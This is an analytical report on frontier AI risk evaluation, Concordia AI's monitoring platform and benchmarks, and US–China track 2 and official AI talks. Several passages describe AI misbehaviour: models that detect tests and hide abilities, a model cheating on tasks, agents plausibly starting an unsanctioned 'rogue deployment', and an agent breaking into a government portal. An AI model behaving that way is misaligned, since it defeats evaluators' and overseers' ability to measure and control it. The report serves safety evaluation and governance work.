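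The developer then decides how to release a model based on its zone. It can publish the weights of a green model. A yellow model gets a limited or staged release, perhaps to vetted researchers first or only through the company's servers. The developer holds back a red model. If evaluators move a model into the red zone after its release, nobody can recall it, and the burden of limiting harm shifts to hosting platforms and society's defences.

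Z.AI had already tried something like the yellow procedure. In August 2026 it gave vetted security partners early access to its model GLM-5.3, then widened access, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. The signatories of the London statement had asked for something close to this in April. This account of the release comes from a document that Z.AI co-wrote.

Tse and colleagues favour filtering out hazardous material before training as a lasting safeguard, because an attacker can't reactivate knowledge that the model never had. Safeguards that developers add later are fragile. Some methods make a model "forget" dangerous knowledge, but researchers have undone them by training the model on as few as ten unrelated examples. Filtering also has limits, since a user can give the model the missing information or let it search for that information.

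The document leaves out loss of control on the grounds that there is no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes this risk worse than proprietary release does. This omission is hard to justify, because a developer that publishes a model's weights gives up the ability to watch for signs that the model is escaping supervision and shut it down. The document promises to add the risk if evidence appears, but by its own reasoning about yellow lines, a threshold should give warning before the harm occurs.

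Most of the research that Tse and colleagues cite in this document on tampering and durable safeguards is Western, and the reviewers included Stephen Casper, an American researcher who co-wrote several of the cited papers. Concordia AI held workshops on the subject in Paris and, with FAR.AI, in Shanghai. A Chinese developer then put its name to the document, which has not happened with most of the joint texts.

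### The monitoring platform and its benchmarks

Concordia AI launched the monitoring platform with a report for the third quarter of 2025. The report covered models from 15 leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, in four domains: cyber offence, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. Concordia AI describes the platform as the first in China to focus on catastrophic risks. Its staff wanted to compare developers and track changes over time, which companies' own assessments don't allow because each company tests differently.

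The testing mostly used published benchmarks built by others. The main ones came from American universities, companies and nonprofits. The clearest Chinese exception was SciKnowEval, from Zhejiang University. A "jailbreak" in this table is a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards.

| Benchmark | Made by | What it tests | Result in the first report |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Cyber | Center for AI Safety, Scale AI | Knowledge useful for cyberattacks | Top score rose from 68.9 to 88.0 in a year |
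| CyberSecEval 2 | Meta | Exploiting software flaws | Top score rose from 55.4 to 91.7 |
| CyBench | Stanford | Capture-the-flag exercises | Top score rose from 25.0 to 40.0 |
| BioLP-bench | Igor Ivanov | Finding errors in biology protocols | Four models beat human experts |
| LAB-Bench, cloning | FutureHouse | Planning DNA cloning | Two models beat human experts |
| LAB-Bench, sequences | FutureHouse | Understanding DNA and proteins | Best model 71.5, human experts 79 |
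| SciKnowEval | Zhejiang University | Refusing harmful biology questions | 40% of models refused over 80%; 35% refused under half |
| SOSBench, biology | University of Washington and others | Refusing hazardous requests | 15% of models refused over 80%; 35% refused under 20% |
| SOSBench, chemistry | University of Washington and others | Refusing hazardous requests | 30% of models refused over 80%; 25% refused under 40% |
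| StrongREJECT | UC Berkeley | Resisting 31 jailbreak methods | 40% of models scored above 80; 20% below 60 |
| MASK | Center for AI Safety, Scale AI | Honesty | Four models scored above 80; 30% below 50 |

The British institute's findings support the biological results. The institute reports that models now outperform experts with doctorates at troubleshooting laboratory work, which is close to what BioLP-bench measures. Because the two organisations used different tests, their agreement is better evidence than either result alone.

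### How the Risk Index combines capability and safety

For each domain, Concordia AI gives a model a Capability Score, which is higher for more dangerous abilities, and a Safety Score, which is higher for better safeguards or behaviour. The Risk Index combines the two scores, rising with capability and falling with safety.

The rule for combining capability and safety results matters as much as the tests. For example, a simple rule for comparing two hypothetical models, which is not Concordia AI's own formula, would multiply each model's capability by the share of safety it lacks.

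- Model A has a capability of 90 and a safety score of 90. The missing share is 10%, so its index is 90 × 0.10 = 9.
- Model B has a capability of 40 and a safety score of 60. The missing share is 40%, so its index is 40 × 0.40 = 16.

Multiplying capability by missing safety ranks model B as riskier. Averaging them reverses the order, because model A gets (90 + 10) ÷ 2 = 50 and model B gets (40 + 40) ÷ 2 = 40. Both rules are defensible. Multiplying makes sense if the safeguards will hold. If an attacker can remove them, model A is the greater concern, because its capability of 90 is then available to anyone.

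Concordia AI also reports a "Risk Pareto Frontier", which avoids this choice. It is the set of models for which no other model has both a higher Capability Score and a lower Safety Score. Models A and B would both be on it, because A is more capable and B is less safe. A reader who distrusts the index can look at this set instead, though it doesn't rank the models within it.

The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, has a separate index with a similar name on its AI Dashboard. According to AI Safety Newsletter's *Evaluating Frontier Models, New Gemini and Claude, Preemption is Back*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest risk score there. Concordia AI also found consistently low risk in the Claude family. This agreement is encouraging, but the two results are not fully independent because the Center for AI Safety helped make two of the benchmarks that Concordia AI uses.

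### Results from 2025 to July 2026

In the first report, the highest Risk Index that any model had reached rose over the year in every domain: by 31% in cyber offence, 38% in biological risks, 17% in chemical risks and 50% in loss of control. Because this is the highest score to date, it can only rise or stay the same, and it reflects the riskiest model rather than the typical one.

Risk levels stayed low throughout for OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models. For DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and MiniMax, cyber, biological and chemical risks rose early and then fell. Loss-of-control risk rose sharply for Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, and biological risk rose steeply for Tencent's Hunyuan. These results do not clearly favour either American or Chinese models. Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation, reported two American companies as the most consistent performers, which is some evidence of its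 impartiality.

Reasoning models were much more capable than other models but roughly as safe. They made up most of the Risk Pareto Frontier. This matches the Shanghai laboratory's finding that the models in the yellow zone for self-replication and deception were reasoning models.

On 29 May 2026, Concordia AI reported that by the first quarter of the year, safeguards against misuse were improving while safety in the loss-of-control domain stagnated. One likely reason is that developers know how to train a model to refuse a question about nerve gas and can easily check whether it does, but they have no equally direct way to train a model to be honest about its own actions when lying would get it a better result.

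Later tests by Gray Swan, an American AI security company, indicate how well misuse safeguards can now work. On its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in November 2026, attackers seeking help with chemical weapons broke through the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in 1.4% of single attempts and those of Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 5.7%. Real attackers can try repeatedly, however, and if attempts were independent, a 1.4% success rate would give them about a 50% chance of at least one success in 50 attempts. Gemini 4 Neon also cheated in 8.0% of runs on ordinary tasks, which Gray Swan classifies under loss of control.

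Concordia AI launched version 2.0 of the platform at the World AI Conference on 19 July 2026. In August it announced that risk indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold. That is a far larger change than the 17% to 50% in the first report, and the models alone probably do not account for it.

The older benchmarks left too little room for higher capability scores alone to explain a severalfold rise in the index. A model that matched all three of the best cyber scores in the first report would average about 73 out of 100, so even a perfect model would score only 37% higher. Safety scores on the same tests would have had to collapse to produce such a rise, yet two months earlier Concordia AI had found that misuse safeguards were improving. Harder tests or a new scale probably explain a good part of the rise, at least in the three misuse domains. An increase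 is credible because models did become much more capable over the period, but the difference between the 2025 and July 2026 indices is not a reliable measure of how much the danger grew.

The threshold is more useful than the multiple because it can be tied to a decision. Framework 2.0, released the same month, includes yellow lines that call for stronger safeguards. If the platform's threshold corresponds to one of these lines, a developer whose model crosses it knows what Concordia AI recommends doing next, although Concordia AI can't enforce the recommendation.

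### What the tests can miss

Public benchmarks let anyone check the platform's work, and they let a small organisation in Beijing run the same tests as a laboratory in California. But published questions also end up in training data, and a model that has seen the answers will score well without the ability the test is meant to measure. Gray Swan keeps its questions private for this reason. This contamination probably explains some of the rise in scores on knowledge tests such as WMDP-Cyber, and less of the rise on CyBench, where a model has to carry out an attack.

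Refusal tests have a different weakness. A model that refused every question about biology would get a perfect score but be useless to a biologist. The tests also measure only a model's safeguards, which matters most for open-weight models because their safeguards can be removed. Concordia AI found that open-weight and proprietary models were generally on a par in capability and safety, with open-weight models notably lower only in biological risks. That comparison is fair for people who use the models unmodified, but not for attackers who can remove the safeguards. Tse and colleagues, from the same organisation, wrote a year later that tests of inputs and outputs give only a lower bound on the worst that a model can do.

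Weak elicitation also lowers scores, and miclchen warns in *Best Practices for Mitigating AI Loss-of-Control Risk* that it weakens any argument that a model is too limited to do harm. An organisation that tests models from 15 developers every quarter can't spend weeks on each model, so its capability scores are best read as minimums.

The platform's results can still be useful for comparing models. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (Frontier Model Forum, 2025) describes a common method in which evaluators infer a new model's relative risk by comparing it with models they have already tested. If testers under-elicit every model to the same degree, the ranking is right even though the measured capabilities are too low. But the degree often differs between models. A simple test understates a model that does best with tools and long reasoning more than it understates a plain chatbot, so the platform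 may understate the newest models most.

Access is a harder limit, because Concordia AI can test an American company's model only as customers receive it, after release and with the company's filters in place. The company may be running its most capable systems internally months earlier. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes testing the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, with private information about how the companies used them. METR concluded that agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge. Testing through a public interface could not have supported this conclusion, because it depends on what the agents could access inside the company and who was monitoring them.

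This affects the loss-of-control domain most. Concordia AI uses honesty on MASK as an early-warning indicator for loss of control, reasoning that a dishonest model may misrepresent its abilities or intentions. This is a reasonable proxy, but a model can answer a questionnaire honestly and still take actions its users didn't authorise, and a model that lies readily can be too incompetent to escape anyone's control. Concordia AI's finding that safety in this domain has stagnated therefore describes the behaviour it measured, and the link to an actual loss of control is still uncertain.

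Models that can detect when they are being tested make this worse. Tse and colleagues acknowledge that frontier models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. Such a model might behave well because it detects a well-known benchmark, raising its Safety Score, or hide an ability, lowering its Capability Score. Either error would make the Risk Index too low. These errors may also grow as models improve, so a flat or falling index could mean that models have become safer or better at detecting tests.

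Tse and colleagues recommend that developers repeat the relevant tests whenever they materially change the training data, the tools or the form of release, and that auditors have full access to a model's weights and internal states. They also recommend that, before an open-weight release, testers attack the model as a real adversary would, by retraining it and editing its weights. Concordia AI could do this with any open-weight model on its platform without asking permission, because it can download the weights, but it would need the developer's help to do the same with Claude or GPT.

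## The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue and the official US–China talks

The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) run a track 2 dialogue on AI and national security. Its members are mostly security scholars and former officials, whereas the International Dialogues bring together scientists. If unofficial talks influence official ones, that influence should be easiest to find in this dialogue, because its members know how governments negotiate and which officials to contact.

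### A dialogue of former officials

The dialogue began in 2019. Fu Ying, the former vice foreign minister who later signed the Beijing red lines, headed the Tsinghua centre, and John Allen, a retired Marine general, was president of Brookings. In December 2020 they published a joint article in *Noema*, the Berggruen Institute's magazine, arguing that the two countries should work out norms for military AI despite their rivalry.

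Ryan Hass and R. David Edelman, two American participants in track 2 talks on AI, both worked in the Obama White House, Hass on China and Edelman on technology. In the Brookings podcast episode *From Geneva* (2026), they draw on seven years of these talks to discuss AI-enabled cyber and biological risks and the prospects for new government negotiations. The scientists' London statement focuses mainly on the same risks, so the two kinds of dialogue now overlap more than they did in 2019.

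Much of the Brookings–Tsinghua group's work is on shared definitions. Suppose both governments promise to keep a human "involved" in any decision to strike. One might mean that an officer approves each target, while the other means that an officer can cancel an attack the machine has already begun. Each could later accuse the other of breaking the promise. A group that compares the English and Chinese terms can find this difference before the governments commit to the wording.

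The members also work through scenarios. In another invented case, an AI system steers a naval drone into a foreign patrol boat, and its owner says nobody ordered the collision. The Chinese participants explain what Beijing would conclude in the first hour, the Americans do the same for Washington, and the group looks for information that would have calmed each side. Former officials are better suited to this than computer scientists because the answer depends on who briefs a president and what that person fears.

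The group's publications include essays by members from both sides and a glossary of AI terms. A glossary gets less press coverage than an IDAIS statement, but it contains no demands on governments, so negotiators can use it without endorsing anyone's policy.

Dong Ting, a CISS fellow, argues in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (Dong, 2026) that rivals should develop ways to check each other's claims before they try to build trust. Developers could keep tamper-evident records of what a model did, and cryptographic methods could prove facts about it to outsiders without exposing its weights. Dong also thinks that Beijing can't separate an evaluation system based on closed American models from the interests of the companies that make them, which is a useful warning for any American official who plans to offer China a ready-made test.

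Other private channels have different strengths. The *Financial Times* reported in January 2024 that the Shaikh Group, a mediation organisation, had brought staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere together with Chinese experts in Geneva in July and October 2023. The Carnegie Endowment's China AI Initiative contributes research based on fieldwork and Chinese-language sources.

### The official record

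央视新闻's *中美AI “拐点”？* (2026), a report by China's state broadcaster, gives the official chronology up to September 2026. The Shenzhen meeting followed in November.

| Date | Meeting | Result on AI |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Biden and Xi, San Francisco | Agreement to hold government talks |
| 14 May 2024 | Officials, Geneva | Discussion of technical risks and global governance |
| November 2024 | Biden and Xi, Lima | Statement that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons |
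| May 2026 | Trump and Xi, Beijing | Agreement to start a new government dialogue |
| September 2026 | Trump and Xi, Washington | Dialogue established; agreement on an incident channel |
| 19 November 2026 | Trump and Xi, Shenzhen | Understanding on human involvement in military decisions, according to the American side |

The first official talks, held in Geneva, achieved little. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment writes in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026) that the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese sent foreign policy experts who wanted Washington to lift its export controls. Asia Society instead blames staffing on both sides. Officials from the National Security Council and the State Department led the American delegation, and the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the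 Chinese one. None of these offices tests models or has authority over them. The two accounts differ on how much technical expertise the Americans had, but they agree that the Chinese delegation was not technical. Better staffing would have helped only if both governments had also wanted to discuss the same subject.

**Lima.** Asia Society described the nuclear statement as the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries as of June 2026. The statement covers the decision to use a nuclear weapon but leaves out much of what could go wrong beforehand. For example, a human with full control of the launch could still act on a false warning from an AI system.

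In May 2026, China announced the new dialogue as a formal result of the summit. A month later, the US government had not issued a matching statement.

The talks that led to the September agreement were part of trade negotiations. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng met in New York a few days before the summit. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), China's commerce ministry counted the meeting as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultations. That is why it could be called the "first" more than two years after Geneva. It also means that economic officials, who had no leading role in 2024, now run the process.

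At the New York talks, the United States proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that threaten national security, as Roytburg reports in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026). The less specific summit text sets up a channel for incidents, but the White House did not say what counts as an incident, as Stan points out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026). In June 2026, for example, an OpenAI agent collecting medical data broke into an Australian government health portal. If an American agent did the same in China, the text doesn't make clear whether Washington would have to report it, or how quickly.

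The two governments also want different outcomes from the dialogue. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, insisted that it must not "drift toward global governance". China's foreign ministry described the United Nations as the main channel for governing AI and the bilateral dialogue as one channel among others, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Officials can still warn each other about a runaway agent, but these positions make it harder to turn the dialogue into a body that sets rules.

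It is not clear whether the incident channel is operating yet. Kevin Rudd, the former Australian prime minister, told 央视新闻 that, as he understood it, the channel was already running by early October. 虎嗅's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a commentary published a week earlier, described it as still a concept and noted that no Chinese agency had openly taken responsibility for it. In November Bessent still spoke of an agreement to establish the channel. Rudd may have heard about a working contact between officials that neither side had announced. Such a contact would be useful in an emergency, but it would fall short of a staffed line with agreed rules.

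### The meeting due in November

Under the September agreement, the White House promised the dialogue's next exchange by November, while Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) put it in November. Bessent had already told an American broadcaster that senior officials would meet in Shenzhen in about two months to discuss AI risks and the hotline, according to 凤凰卫视's *美财长：中美将在深圳继续讨论AI问题* (2026).

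Shortly before the meeting, on 10 November, Bessent raised expectations by saying that the two sides would exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, The Straits Times, 2026). This would have been the first official exchange to deal directly with the work of AI safety institutes.

Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Afterwards, Trump told NBC that both thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but that they had not defined the term, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day, Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should start without a human, according to *Trump, Xi agreed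 that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. A week later, neither government had explained how the understanding would work, as Udinmwen noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

It is less certain whether the dialogue itself met. Bessent's list of achievements, as Reuters reported it, includes the military understanding but not a meeting of officials on AI or the exchange of testing methods that he had predicted ten days earlier. The officials may have met quietly in Shenzhen, or the two governments may count the leaders' conversation as the promised exchange. As of early December 2026, the evidence confirms a conversation between leaders but not a working meeting about how to test models. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

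### Did unofficial talks prepare the official ones?

Participants in unofficial talks often believe that their work influences governments. They know what they told an official, but they usually don't know what the official did with it, what other advice the official received, or whether the government had already decided. They also have an interest in believing that they have influence, because it would justify the time and money spent on the talks.

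The official documents are more neutral but contain little evidence. Xinhua's notice of the September agreement is a few sentences long and credits no outside group, though governments rarely credit think tanks in summit texts. The best remaining method is to ask whether each official step can be explained without unofficial talks.

The timing suggests nongovernmental influence most strongly for the Geneva talks, but Biden and Xi were looking for something to agree on and would probably have chosen AI anyway. The Shaikh Group held meetings in July and October 2023, the first International Dialogue followed at the end of October, and the two presidents agreed to official talks at their San Francisco summit in November. The *Financial Times* reported that the White House knew about the Shaikh Group's meetings. However, ChatGPT had also drawn governments' attention to AI that year, and both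 countries sent delegations to Bletchley Park two weeks before the summit.

The nuclear statement is the closest match in subject to the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue. The dialogue's members had been discussing AI and national security for five years when Biden and Xi met in Lima, and Fu Ying had the standing to take an idea to Chinese officials. However, the United States, Britain and France had already promised in 2022 to keep humans in control of decisions about nuclear weapons, and American officials then publicly urged China to do the same. Official policy is therefore enough to explain why the United States agreed to the statement. China's agreement is harder to explain. Unofficial talks could have helped to persuade Chinese officials, but that would have happened in private conversations.

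The incident channel has too many possible origins to trace it to any one of them. Hotlines are standard in diplomacy, and Moscow and Washington set up theirs in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, told CCTV News that his company had discussed something like a "red telephone" for AI. Bessent had his own reasons to want a channel, since he had warned months earlier that attackers could use AI against American banks.

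虎嗅 offers a more dramatic explanation for the channel. CNN reported on 18 September that, in the spring of 2026, an American military analyst had used a chatbot to assess a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying nuclear weapon components to Iran. Aircraft were already in the air and special forces were preparing to board when a senior analyst reread the report and found it baseless. Bessent and He met on 20 September, and the governments announced the channel on 26 September.

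Neither government has linked the events, and China's foreign ministry said it did not know about the case. The story was published in September, so it can't explain why the two leaders had already agreed in principle in May. The near miss itself might explain their agreement if officials on both sides knew about it by then, but there is no sign that they did. The story does show the limits of promises about human control, because people were in charge of the operation throughout and still almost boarded the ship.

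Better evidence of influence would have several parts:

- a dated proposal from an unofficial group, with some detail that officials were unlikely to invent on their own
- a record that a responsible official received it before the government settled its position
- the same detail in a draft or final official text
- confirmation from an official who had no part in the unofficial talks

The September agreement defines neither an incident nor a deadline, so it has no distinctive details to compare with earlier track 2 proposals. If a track 2 group had proposed in 2025 that each country report, within 24 hours and through its cyber emergency centre, any AI agent that enters a foreign network without instructions, and the agreement had included all three elements, coincidence would be hard to believe. If the governments later publish rules for the channel, those rules will provide a much better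 test of whether track 2 proposals influenced the official talks.

So far, the case that unofficial talks influenced official ones is weakest for the 2026 agreements, the most substantial official steps to date. Those agreements came out of trade negotiations under a Republican administration, while the best-known American participants in the Brookings talks served under Obama. These participants may still have useful contacts, but they are not obvious advisers to Bessent. The unofficial talks probably gave officials on both sides some familiar terms and a sense of what the other side would discuss. There is no good evidence that they caused any of the official steps, or that those steps would have failed without them.

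The clearest benefit of the unofficial talks is continuity. More than two years passed between the Geneva meeting and the talks in New York, and the State Department post whose holder had helped lead the American delegation disappeared after the change of administration. Hass and Edelman's seven years of talks span three administrations. A newly appointed official who wants to know what Chinese experts accepted or rejected in 2021 can ask people who were there.

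### What intermediaries are for once governments talk

Asia Society's analysis suggests that unofficial dialogues are still needed even when the two governments hold official talks. It describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both governments, in which the people who know how to test frontier models are not the people who can make decisions about them. When leaders endorse talks under these conditions, they get a channel but nobody who can turn a conversation into action.

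CAISI has most of the US government's expertise in testing frontier models but little political standing. In April 2026 the White House pushed out its new director, Collin Burns, after four days because he had worked at Anthropic. In June officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations while the government implemented a new executive order. Under that order, developers can voluntarily give the government up to 30 days of early access to a model for classified tests of its cyber abilities. The Energy Department and its nuclear security agency have run secret tests of Anthropic's models for nuclear risks since 2024. Bessent leads the talks with China, but his staff is small and the Treasury has little experience with AI.

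China's cyberspace regulator, its industry, science, foreign and security ministries, and the army all have a stake in AI policy. As a result, an American delegation that wants to compare testing methods may meet officials who have to consult their agencies before answering any technical question. Asia Society expects a working arrangement, with technical exchanges at one level and political supervision at another, to take at least one to two years to build.

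Intermediaries can supply some of the missing expertise. They can find out which Chinese laboratory has run a certain test, prepare a glossary, or suggest questions that both delegations can answer without revealing secrets. At a Brookings event in October 2026, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment suggested exchanges on evaluating loss-of-control risks and on testing models that may behave differently when they recognise a test, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). He argued that such exchanges could improve safety without binding either country.

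James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, said at the same event that the two sides lack the data for arms control and see the risks too differently. He considered standards and guidelines more realistic. Working on these also favours a role for intermediaries, since experts can draft a testing guideline for officials to adopt later, whereas only governments can negotiate limits on weapons.

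But intermediaries can't supply authority, and a lack of expertise is only part of the American problem. The administration already had a centre that could evaluate models, yet it removed the director and withheld the reports. More advice from Brookings or Carnegie would not have changed that. Asia Society itself accepts that mistrust and competition are more fundamental than bureaucracy. Better staffing would not have prevented the Commerce Department from further restricting China's access to advanced chips on 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting.

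Official talks may make unofficial ones more productive. Kyle Chan of Brookings argued in October that an official dialogue matters because it gives people in China a "green light from the top" to engage. A Chinese laboratory director who was unsure whether to discuss a failed safety test with foreigners runs less risk in doing so once Xi has endorsed an exchange on AI risks. But if the official dialogue stalls, the same director may conclude that such discussions are no longer permitted.

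The term "incident" is still undefined, and defining it is the most obvious job for a group like the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue. 虎嗅 reports that the main dispute is over who decides whether an event is a serious threat to national security, and that China wants an equal say in the definition. Chan suggested starting with "selective sharing", in which the two sides discuss limited information about incidents, including cases that are already public. Former officials could imagine the Australian break-in happening at a Chinese ministry or an American hospital, and work out who would call whom, what they would have to disclose, and what the other side would believe. Bessent's and He's offices would still have to adopt the answers.

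## What an intermediary can pass on about evaluation

The exchange of testing methods that Bessent predicted before the Shenzhen summit could have involved very different things. A tester can quickly email a list of questions, but teaching someone to bring out a model's full ability takes much longer, and no tester can pass on a government's power to delay a release. The same is true when an intermediary arranges the exchange.

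### The parts of an evaluation

An evaluation that ends in a decision has seven parts.

| Part | Usually public? | Can a meeting teach it? | What only a developer or government can supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk scenario: who might do what harm, and how | In outline | Yes, in outline | Detailed attack paths, intelligence on real attackers |
| Test items: the questions or tasks | Yes for public benchmarks, no for the most dangerous items | How testers wrote and checked them | Private test sets |
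| Elicitation: bringing out the model's full ability | General principles only | Partly | A closed model without its safeguards, or permission to retrain it |
| Scoring: the rules for marking answers | Yes | Yes | Full logs of tests on unreleased models |
| Human baseline: how well people do on the same tasks | Yes | Yes | Results on secret or hazardous tasks |
| Threshold: the score that changes the decision | Often, but vaguely | The reasoning behind it | Thresholds used in classified tests |
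| Decision: release, restrict or stop | Sometimes, afterwards | No | The authority to decide |

The Frontier Model Forum, a group of AI companies, sorts information from biological tests into three tiers in its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*. Anyone may see the research question, the general method, the results on public benchmarks and how well human participants did. Full threat models and detailed methods should go only to trusted networks of researchers, developers and government agencies. Private datasets and a model's specific weaknesses should go only to people who need them to reduce the risk. The tier can also change with the result, since a finding that would normally be public may reveal a weakness that nobody has fixed. A team may therefore not know what it can share until it has run the test, which makes it hard to promise an exchange in advance.

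Evaluators who can't share test items can still share much about them. In *What information should AI evaluators share?* (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada), the Canadian safety institute recommends that evaluators describe how they made and validated a dataset, and give invented sample questions if necessary. The institute would also let evaluators send details of successful jailbreaks to trusted parties, such as members of the international network of institutes, but a Chinese tester couldn't count on receiving them.

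Scoring is the easiest part to teach. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), public guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, says evaluators should mark every model's answers by the same rules. If an AI model does the marking, they should check a sample against human judgement. They should also consider a human baseline, because without one it is hard to know whether a score of 10% is strong or weak. But the guidance excludes the interpretation of results, so it is little help with setting the threshold or making the decision.

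Elicitation is much harder to pass on, though its general principles have been public for years. METR (2024) recommended giving a model tools, a command line and room to reason step by step, and described its own recommendations as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses". UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* calls elicitation "part science, part craft" and notes that current methods transfer poorly between models and tasks. The institute published a checklist for the scientific part and set up a working group so that its own researchers could learn the more intuitive part from each other. Outside researchers are therefore unlikely to learn the craft at a two-day workshop.

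An intermediary can explain why a developer chose a certain threshold. A regulator in Beijing may still have good reasons to choose another, since a threshold depends partly on how much risk a society will accept.

### One test, two verdicts

In an invented example, two teams test the same open-weight model for its ability to carry out cyberattacks. They use the same 400 tasks and count a task as solved only if the model retrieves a hidden file. They have agreed that a model that solves at least half the tasks should go to vetted users first. They keep 100 tasks for the final score and may practise on the other 300.

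Team A uses the model's standard settings and stops each attempt after 1 million tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes). The model solves 28 of the 100 final tasks. Team A concludes that the developer can publish the weights.

Team B starts with the practice tasks, and the model solves 29% of them at the standard settings. The team reads the logs of failed attempts and notices that the model often finds the file but reports it in the wrong format. Clearer instructions raise the success rate to 38%, better tools to 51%, and a limit of 20 million tokens to 64%. Team B runs the 100 final tasks only after making these changes, and the model solves 63. Team B concludes that the model should go to vetted users first.

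Chance doesn't explain the difference. The Canadian institute recommends that evaluators report a confidence interval, the range in which the score would probably fall on a different set of similar questions. In this example, the 95% intervals are about 20% to 38% for Team A and 53% to 72% for Team B, so they don't overlap. Each team could honestly report that the model was clearly on one side of the threshold.

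Team A measured what a user gets with little effort, and Team B measured what a patient attacker might get. If the threshold is about attackers, Team B's result is the relevant one. But a higher score isn't automatically better evidence. If Team B had adjusted its instructions using the 100 final tasks, its 63 might only mean that it had tailored the setup to those tasks. The network's guidance describes this as one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

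Team A already has the 400 tasks, so an intermediary who brought only those would change nothing. If the intermediary also brought Team B's instructions, tools and token limit, Team A could probably reproduce Team B's result of 63, but the same settings might work badly with the next model. Team A would learn more from the logs of failed attempts and an explanation of how Team B read them.

UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates how long a cyber task can be, in hours of work for a skilled person, before a model's chance of success falls below 80%. For the best models, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task increased the estimate from about 2 hours to about 14. An intermediary can't simply supply a factor for converting results between token limits, because newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones, and on a benchmark of health questions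 no model gained anything beyond its usual limit.

Concordia AI and the American institute CAISI also got very different results from the hacking benchmark CyBench in 2025. According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 74% in CAISI's test. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, a summary of Concordia AI's first report, gives 40.0 as the top score among all the models tested, which included GPT-5. With a threshold of 50%, GPT-5 would have been above the line in CAISI's test and below it in Concordia AI's. The gap could come from differences in elicitation, in the choice of tasks or in how successes were counted, and the headline figures don't show which.

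When CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, it first reproduced the developer's own score on a public science benchmark, which helped to rule out a faulty setup. CAISI's scores on a software engineering benchmark still tend to be lower than other evaluators', and it says the likely reasons are differences in instructions, supporting software and token limits. If two laboratories published this much about their settings, they could at least find out why their results differed.

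### What Chinese tests measure

Better elicitation doesn't help if two sides test for different things. CAICT, a state-affiliated academy, runs China's most regularly updated safety tests. In a November 2025 report summarised by Concordia AI, it found that Chinese and foreign benchmarks use similar techniques but cover different subjects. Foreign tests emphasise frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese tests focus more on whether a model complies with domestic laws, policies and values.

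CAICT launched its AI Safety Benchmark in April 2024. *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a survey from that year, lists gender bias, violent content and "public order and morality" among the subjects of CAICT's tests, along with "anti-human inclinations" and "appeals for rights", which may reflect concern about losing control of AI. In ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*, Jeffrey Ding translates what is apparently the last category as "appeal for power". Asking for rights and seeking power would worry a safety researcher for different reasons, so an English reader needs to see the test questions. Under either translation, CAICT was testing what a model writes, while the Beijing red line on power seeking concerns what a model does.

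During 2025 CAICT published results on only two subjects, hallucination (false statements that a model presents as fact) and the security of coding models. The coding tests closely resemble Western tests for cyber misuse, in both the danger they cover and the method they use. CAICT tested 15 open models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu, and found that people without expertise could get working attack code in 32.7% of attempts. It rated nine models as medium risk and two as high risk.

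On 10 February 2026 CAICT released version 2.0 of the benchmark, which adds a separate category for frontier risks. According to Concordia AI, the category includes self-awareness, deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. CAICT also added tests for AI agents and for sectors such as energy and finance. These changes bring its list of subjects much closer to the British institute's.

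According to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, CAICT tests registered models in June and July, then issues certificates and publicises the results. The tests on offer covered coding models, smartphones and development platforms, among others. Concordia AI noted that the categories announced for the first half of the year covered only part of the new benchmark, and that it was unclear when CAICT would test the rest. Certificates may not encourage developers to volunteer for tests of dangerous capabilities, because companies use good results to impress customers and have little commercial reason to take a test that might show their model can help build a weapon.

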